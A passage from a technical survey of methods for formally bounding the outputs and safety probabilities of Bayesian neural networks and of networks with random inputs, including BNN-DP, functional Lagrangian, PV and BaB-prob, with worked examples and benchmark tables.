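A wider cut-off keeps more of the posterior, but it also widens the ranges and loosens the bounds. At five standard deviations, the 48-neuron network keeps 99.9 percent of its posterior, and a digit classifier with one layer of 512 neurons keeps 79 percent. For regression, discarding even a tiny share prevents a guarantee about the full posterior, unless a separate argument limits the discarded share's effect on the mean.

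The method is fully sound if the weights have bounded support and are independent between layers. These conditions hold for dropout networks and for BNNs that draw their weights from a truncated Gaussian when they make predictions.

### Averaging before relaxing

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, handles the full Gaussian posterior. It treats the network as a random process in which each layer is one step. The state is the vector of values in the current layer, and the next layer's random weights determine the next state. "DP" stands for dynamic programming, which solves such problems backward from the last step.

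Let V_k(h) be the average final result if layer k has the values h. These are the value functions. For the last hidden layer, V_K(h) is an average over the output weights alone. Each earlier function follows from the next one:

V_(k−1)(h) = E[V_k(σ(W h + b))],

where the average is over the weights W and biases b between the two layers. At the input, V_0(x) is the BNN's average prediction. These are also the functions that would make the functional Lagrangian exact. BNN-DP encloses each one between simpler functions, and if an upper function lies above V_k, its average lies above V_(k−1).

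The order of the operations matters. Once h is fixed, each pre-activation is a sum of independent normal variables with known coefficients, so it is itself normal. We can then average over the weights exactly, before any relaxation. If a pre-activation has mean μ and standard deviation s, its average after the ReLU is an integral over the positive values only. Writing z = μ + s·t, where t is standard normal, gives

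E[ReLU(z)] = ∫ (μ + s·t) φ(t) dt, from t = −μ/s to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral of φ over this range is Φ(μ/s), the probability that t is below μ/s. The integral of t·φ(t) is φ(μ/s). Therefore

E[ReLU(z)] = μ·Φ(μ/s) + s·φ(μ/s).

For a standard normal pre-activation, the mean ReLU output is φ(0) = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An interval of three standard deviations either side of the pre-activation's mean would allow any output from 0 to 3.

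In the example network, at x1 = x2 = 1, the first pre-activation has mean 2 and the second has mean 0, both with standard deviation 0.057. The averages after the ReLUs are 2 and 0.023, so the mean output is 2.02. This is the maximum over the input square, because the mean output is convex in x and so reaches its maximum at a corner, and no other corner gives a larger value.

With thousands of inputs, there are too many corners to check, so BNN-DP relaxes the formula. The formula is convex in μ and s together, so a tangent plane bounds it from below and a plane through points on its edge bounds it from above. In the example, s is so small that the upper plane is practically μ/2 + 1, which gives the same bound as for fixed weights.

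| Upper bound in the example | Value | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum of the mean | 2.02 | full posterior |
| Extended CROWN | 3.83 | every network in the box |
| Functional Lagrangian, linear multipliers | 3.2 | posterior cut off at the box |
| BNN-DP, one upper plane | 3.0 | full posterior |

### Several hidden layers

For regression with one hidden layer, V_1 is linear and needs no relaxation. With two or more hidden layers, V_1 is curved and the values in a hidden layer can be arbitrarily large, so no single plane can bound it tightly. BNN-DP therefore divides the space of each layer's values into a main box, which holds most of the probability, and the region outside it. It uses separate linear bounds for each region and weights them by the region's probability.

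The outer region also has a finite effect on the mean, because the tails of a normal distribution shrink much faster than a linear function grows. This avoids the problem that made the weight-box bound infinite for regression. The division is easier too, because it involves neurons instead of weights. For a fixed input to the layer, a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean holds 84 percent of the probability over 64 neurons. Such a box over the 4,096 weights between two layers of this size holds 0.0015 percent.

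BNN-DP can split the main box further, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Adams and colleagues used two regions per hidden layer in almost all their experiments. For classification, they bound the softmax by its smallest and largest values in each region of the output space.

BNN-DP assumes that weights are independent if they are in different layers or lead into different neurons. Weights into the same neuron may be correlated, since their weighted sum is still normally distributed. Adams and colleagues say the method could handle other correlations by dividing up the space of the correlated weights, but this would bring back the difficulty that BNN-DP avoids. For a posterior made of samples, they suggest relaxing the average of the sampled networks instead.

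### How tight are BNN-DP's bounds?

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the functional Lagrangian (FL) on two regression tasks, a noisy sine function of two inputs and the movement of a robot arm. The table shows the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on the mean output, for networks with 256 neurons per layer. Smaller values are better. FL used a cut-off of five standard deviations.

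| Hidden layers | Input change | Sine, BNN-DP | Sine, FL | Robot arm, BNN-DP | Robot arm, FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 3.0 | 0.040 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 599 | 0.968 | 9,421 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 69.5 | 3.4 million |

BNN-DP's bounds are far tighter, but they loosen quickly with depth. From one layer to three, the distance grows about 350-fold on the sine task and 1,700-fold on the robot arm, even though the allowed input change is 20 times smaller. With three layers, the bounds are too wide to be useful on either task. Narrower networks have tighter bounds, and with 64 neurons per layer, the three-layer distances are 0.477 on the sine task and 0.348 on the robot arm.

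With one hidden layer, width barely affects BNN-DP. On the sine task, the distance was 0.041 with 64 neurons and 0.039 with 512, while for the functional Lagrangian it rose from 1.8 to 6.4. Wide posteriors also loosen the functional Lagrangian's bounds. On a one-input sine task, its range for the mean of a network with 2,048 neurons was [−1.68, 0.59] when the researchers cut off the weights at one standard deviation, and [−7.07, 9.31] at three. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of the worst combination of weights at each layer.

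For classifiers, they measured the largest pixel change for which each method could prove that the prediction stays the same, so larger values are better. The table gives averages over 100 test images.

| Hidden layers | Digits, BNN-DP | Digits, FL | Clothing, BNN-DP | Clothing, FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 |
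| 2 × 64 | 0.0073 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |

BNN-DP certified a radius 1.6 to 2.5 times as large on these networks. On those with three layers, however, even the radius it certified is smaller than one brightness step (0.0039).

The functional Lagrangian did better on four convolutional networks, with radii 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as BNN-DP's. These radii were all below 0.0013, and the functional Lagrangian's guarantee covers only the truncated posterior. BNN-DP was more than 100 times faster on these networks, taking a few seconds instead of several minutes.

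### Approximating the whole output distribution

Another approach is to replace the BNN's output distribution with a simpler one and prove a limit on the error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of normal distributions. It measures the error by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance between draws from the two distributions over all ways of pairing the draws. The means of two distributions never differ by more than this distance, so the BNN's average prediction lies within the error limit of the mixture's mean.

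The method works forward through the network:

1. For a fixed input, the first layer's pre-activations are normal.
2. Replace this distribution by a finite set of points, each with its own probability.
3. Apply the activation function to each point.
4. The next layer's random weights turn each point into a normal distribution, so the result is a Gaussian mixture.
5. Merge similar components to keep the mixture small, and repeat from step 2 until the output.

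Steps 2 and 5 introduce errors whose size is known or easy to bound. Each later layer can enlarge the accumulated error by a factor that depends on the size of its weight matrix.

These limits can be cautious. For example, suppose a pre-activation has a standard normal distribution. The best two-point approximation puts probability one half on each of −0.80 and 0.80, and its distance from the original distribution is 0.60. After the ReLU, the points are 0 and 0.80, and their mean of 0.40 equals the true mean. The error limit is still 0.60, because a ReLU can leave distances unchanged.

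The error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of points. Adams and colleagues prove that the total error can be made as small as desired, but the number of points can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. In practice, most of the variation occurs in a few directions, and many of the others need only one point.

The proven limits are much larger than the errors estimated by sampling. Both appear below as fractions of the typical size of the output.

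| Network | Estimated error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 × 128 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| Digits, 2 × 128 | 0.0013 | 0.449 |
| Clothing, 1 × 128 | 0.0002 | 0.070 |
| Clothing, 2 × 128 | 0.028 | 1.45 |
| Colour photographs, dropout and one Bayesian layer | 0.27 | 180 |

Replacing every output with zero would give an error of about 1, so a proven error limit above 1 is not useful. The second hidden layer made the proven limit 9 times larger for digits and 21 times larger for clothing. Adams and colleagues attribute this growth to the norms of the weight matrices, which bound how much each layer can amplify an error.

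The approximation also assumes that layers are independent, and it holds only for a finite set of inputs. It can therefore bound the average prediction for one photograph, but not for every slightly altered copy. Proving adversarial robustness requires bounds that cover all these copies, an extension that Adams and colleagues leave to future research.

*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) starts with a set of possible distributions instead of a single input, and computes sets that provably contain the system's true distribution after any number of steps. The initial set can include every fixed starting point near a given one, so it could in principle represent an input set like T. But the randomness in these systems comes from noise added at each step, and their parameters are fixed.

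### Averages over a finite number of draws

All these bounds concern the exact average over the posterior, but a deployed BNN usually averages only a limited number of draws. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, decide when to stop sampling by using confidence sequences, which are intervals for the average class probabilities, updated after each draw. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, all the intervals contain the true averages at once, so checking them repeatedly does not weaken the guarantee. Sampling stops when the leading class's lower limit exceeds every other class's upper limit.

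They tested the method on 1,000 colour photographs from 100 classes, with a limit of 200 draws per image. It used 48.6 draws on average and reached a decision for 89.9 percent of the images. Its predictions, including those for undecided images, matched the predictions from a 1,000-draw average 99.8 percent of the time. Reaching the same level of agreement with a fixed number of draws required 136 per image and took 2.2 times as long. The guarantee is statistical and applies to one image at a time, so it does not cover altered copies of that image.

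A formal bound on the exact average can also limit how often an average over sampled networks is wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the correct class leads a rival by at least 0.5 in average probability for every input in T. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over 100 newly drawn networks then puts the rival ahead at any given input with probability at most e^(−12.5), about 4 in a million. If the system reuses the same 100 networks for every prediction, an attacker who knows them can search for an input on which their average is wrong. The engineer must then verify the average of those 100 networks directly.

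## Why are random inputs easier to handle than random weights?

Suppose the weights are fixed and the input is random instead. A sensor might add noise to its measurements, or the inputs might describe loan applicants from a known population. We then want the probability that the network gives a safe output for a random input. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, note that this problem is #P-hard, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Random inputs are still easier to handle than random weights, because most networks have far fewer inputs than weights and because the output of a ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear in its inputs.

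### The tail of a linear bound

LBP produces a linear function A·x + d that lies below the margin g(x) for every x in a box T. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, use the same function to bound a probability. Wherever A·x + d is positive, g(x) is positive too, so if the random input X always lies in T,

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(A·X + d > 0).

The right side is easy to compute because A·X is just a weighted sum. If the inputs are independent and each varies symmetrically by at most ε around x0, Hoeffding's inequality gives

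P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖_2²)), where μ = A·x0 + d > 0.

If X is normal with mean x0 and covariance Σ, then A·X + d is normal with mean μ = A·x0 + d and standard deviation s = √(AΣAᵀ). This sum is positive with probability Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

A worst-case proof requires μ to exceed ε‖A‖_1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of 99.99 percent once μ reaches 4.3·ε‖A‖_2. For 784 inputs with equal coefficients, the second threshold is about 15 percent of the first, because random changes to different pixels mostly cancel.

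The measured gains are smaller. On a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified radius over ten images rose from 0.032 with CROWN to 0.056 with a required probability of 99.99 percent, an increase of 76 percent. The average increase was 34 percent with four layers and 11 percent on a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs, also over ten images. Lowering the required probability to 5 percent raised the two-layer radius only to 0.058. At that radius μ is close to zero, so relaxation error cancels nearly the whole margin even for the unaltered image.

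As described, these tests limit the noise to the radius that CROWN had already certified, where the label cannot change. The larger radii are therefore informative only if the noise range grew with them.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) reduces the relaxation error by sampling. The method runs random inputs through the network, records the range of each hidden neuron, and uses these ranges in place of proven pre-activation bounds. The resulting radius is up to 3.31 times PROVEN's. The guarantee is statistical because a rare input can push a neuron outside its sampled range.

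### Inputs outside the box

Normal noise has no upper limit, but the linear bound holds only inside T. A rigorous bound therefore has to subtract the probability of leaving T:

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ Φ(μ/s) − P(X outside T).

Weng and colleagues instead limit each input's standard deviation to a third of the radius, so that 99.7 percent of the noise falls within the radius, and ignore the rest. That is reasonable for one input, but 784 independent inputs at this limit all stay within the radius only 12 percent of the time. If the box extended five standard deviations in each direction, at least one input would fall outside it only 0.05 percent of the time, but the linear bound would be looser.

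The example network shows this trade-off. Suppose both inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, and outputs up to 2.5 are safe. The true probability of a safe output is 0.9999. LBP's usual bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, proves safety in the part of the original square where x1 ≤ 0.5, which has probability 0.929. If we shrink the box to [−0.85, 0.85] for each input, the bound tightens to y ≤ x1 + 1.7 and the probability proven safe rises to 0.976.

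The largest square box that LBP can prove entirely safe contains the input with probability 0.975, so the tail bound barely improves on it when there are two inputs. The tail bound's advantage depends on the ratio ‖A‖_1/‖A‖_2, which can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs.

### Splitting the input space

Splitting T is more effective when there are few inputs. PV, a method by Boetius and colleagues, divides the input space into non-overlapping boxes and bounds the output on each with CROWN. As with weight boxes, the safe boxes give a lower bound on the probability and the unsafe ones give an upper bound. PV then splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability and repeats the process.

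In the example, two cuts are enough, at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5. They give three boxes on which LBP bounds y by 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. All three boxes are safe, and together they contain 0.995 of the probability. PV can get closer to 0.9999 by also splitting the region outside the original square.

PV can also verify statements that combine several probabilities. Suppose it shows that a lender's network approves 30 to 32 percent of one group and 35 to 36 percent of another. Interval arithmetic then bounds the ratio of the first rate to the second between 0.83 and 0.91, which proves that the ratio exceeds 0.8, a common fairness threshold.

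PV is sound. It is also complete if outputs exactly on the safety boundary have probability zero, the combined quantity does not exactly equal its threshold, and the splitting rule eventually cuts every input. The completeness proof does not cover the rule used in the main experiments, which makes whichever cut seems to tighten the bounds most. The proof covers a variant that regularly cuts the longest side instead, and this variant performed about as well.

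On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, PV bounded the share of unsafe inputs between 0.17 and 2.92 percent after ten seconds, and between 1.12 and 1.75 percent after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to find the true value, 1.43 percent. To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built income-prediction problems with one to eight inputs. PV solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but did not solve the eight-input problem within the one-hour limit. With four inputs, running time hardly changed as the network grew, even with a layer of 10,000 neurons, although the larger networks were no more accurate and may have had decision boundaries as simple as those of the smaller ones.

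Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to choose better cuts. They sample inputs whose outputs lie near the safety limit, fit a regression tree to them, and use the tree's branches as cuts. CROWN still checks every box, so unlucky samples waste time but cannot make the bounds false. They argue that the undecided probability eventually falls below any threshold, as in ordinary branch and bound. That argument requires every side of a box to keep shrinking, which a regression tree alone does not guarantee.

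On nine collision-avoidance networks, the method left between 1.5 and 7.6 percent of the probability undecided after at most six and a half minutes. Plain branch and bound, which always split the longest side, reached the two-hour limit on all nine, but PV's usual splitting rule might have done better. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, the method left between 8 and 65 percent undecided. Those runs took at most 34 seconds and ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001, so a longer search could probably decide more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly as inputs are added.

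### Splitting on the signs of neurons

Verifiers for fixed inputs avoid this explosion by splitting on neurons, but the resulting regions are not boxes. In the example, both neurons are on when x1 ≥ |x2|, and the output is then 2·x1. The safe part of this region is a triangle, so its probability is not a product of one probability per input. Boetius and colleagues say the main obstacle to neuron splitting is that such regions are difficult to integrate over.

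Wang and Tsiotras (2025) accept this difficulty in *BaB-prob*. For each branch, LBP gives linear bounds on the output and on the neurons that the branch has split. The probability that several linear inequalities all hold is a lower bound on the branch's safe probability. Once a branch has no unstable neurons left, its upper and lower bounds are equal. A network has finitely many neurons, so the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

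The proof assumes exact probabilities. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random inputs, so their certificates are statistical, with a confidence above 99.99 percent in nearly all cases. They also truncated the noise to a region that holds 99.7 percent of its probability. The table shows how often each method determined within two minutes whether the output was safe with probability at least 0.95. Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing neurons, and the last column gives the better result.

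| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 6 × 256 | 784 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 × 1,024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |

PV did better only on the two sets with four and five inputs. BaB-prob has no comparable limit on the number of inputs, but it slows down as the number of neurons grows, as the two rows for digits show.

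### The same inequality for random weights

The tail argument does not depend on which quantities are random. Let g(x, w) be the safety margin of the network with weights w, and let R be a weight box. LBP over inputs and weights together gives a linear lower bound on g. If we replace its input terms by their minimum over T, only the weights remain:

g(x, w) ≥ c + v·w for every x in T and every w in R.

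Any w in R for which c + v·w is positive is therefore safe for the whole input set. The rest of R has probability at most P(c + v·w ≤ 0), so

P_safe ≥ P(R) − P(c + v·w ≤ 0).

For a Gaussian posterior with mean w0 and covariance Σ, the last term is Φ(−m/s), where m = c + v·w0 and s = √(vΣvᵀ). This formula also covers correlated weights. R may contain unsafe networks, whereas the box-sampling algorithm discards a box if any corner fails.

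This bound is simply a consequence of the inequalities, and the numbers that follow are hand calculations, not experimental results.

Suppose the earlier single neuron, with 512 incoming values of 0.5 and independent weights with standard deviation 0.01, is safe as long as its pre-activation is at most 1 above its mean. The largest safe box centred on the mean weights extends only 0.39 standard deviations in each direction and contains about 10^−265 of the posterior probability. But the pre-activation is exactly linear in the weights, so R can be the whole weight space. The pre-activation's standard deviation is only 0.11, so the tail bound proves that the neuron is unsafe with probability below 10^−18.

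The gain is smaller in the example network, which has six weights with standard deviation 0.04. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, LBP with the better planes gives an upper bound on y of 3.63 plus 0.55 times the sum of four weight deviations (one with its sign reversed). At the worst corner this is 3.85. If outputs up to 3.75 are safe, the box as a whole fails. The largest box that passes lets each weight move by 0.089 and holds 0.85 of the posterior probability. But the linear bound has a standard deviation of only 0.044, so it exceeds 3.75 with probability 0.003. Subtracting this from the original box's posterior probability of 0.928 proves that P_safe is at least 0.92.

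### Why products still block the way

The result can never exceed P(R), so the box R must contain most of the posterior probability. With a million weights, this takes a margin of about five standard deviations on each weight, and the linear bound must hold throughout this wide box.

In the single neuron, the incoming values were constants. In later layers they vary as well, and each product W·h needs one of McCormick's planes. Suppose W can move by kσ either side of its mean, and h ranges over an interval of width D. When W is at its mean and h is in the middle of its range, the plane is off by

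kσD/2.

This error always loosens the bound by a fixed amount, so the errors from different weights add up, while the weights' random deviations partly cancel.

D is also large, because the range of h must cover every network in R. With a margin of 5, the neuron above can move by 12.8 in either direction. If its mean is zero, its value after the ReLU ranges over [0, 12.8]. In the next layer, each product can then be off by 0.05 · 6.4 = 0.32, and the sum of 512 products can be off by 164. Offsets like this lower m, and once m reaches zero, the formula cannot prove that P_safe exceeds one half.

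In the example, making the weights random loosens the linear bound on y at the mean weights from 3 to 3.63, while the true maximum is 2. For the original limit of 2.5, m is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee, although the true P_safe is above 0.999.

Splitting does not solve the problem for random weights as it does for random inputs, because products such as v1·a·x1 remain even when every neuron in a branch is stable, so the bounds can still be loose. Splitting the weight intervals would tighten the planes, but the collision-avoidance networks each have about 13,000 parameters, compared with five inputs. Halving every weight's interval once would create about 2^13,000 boxes.
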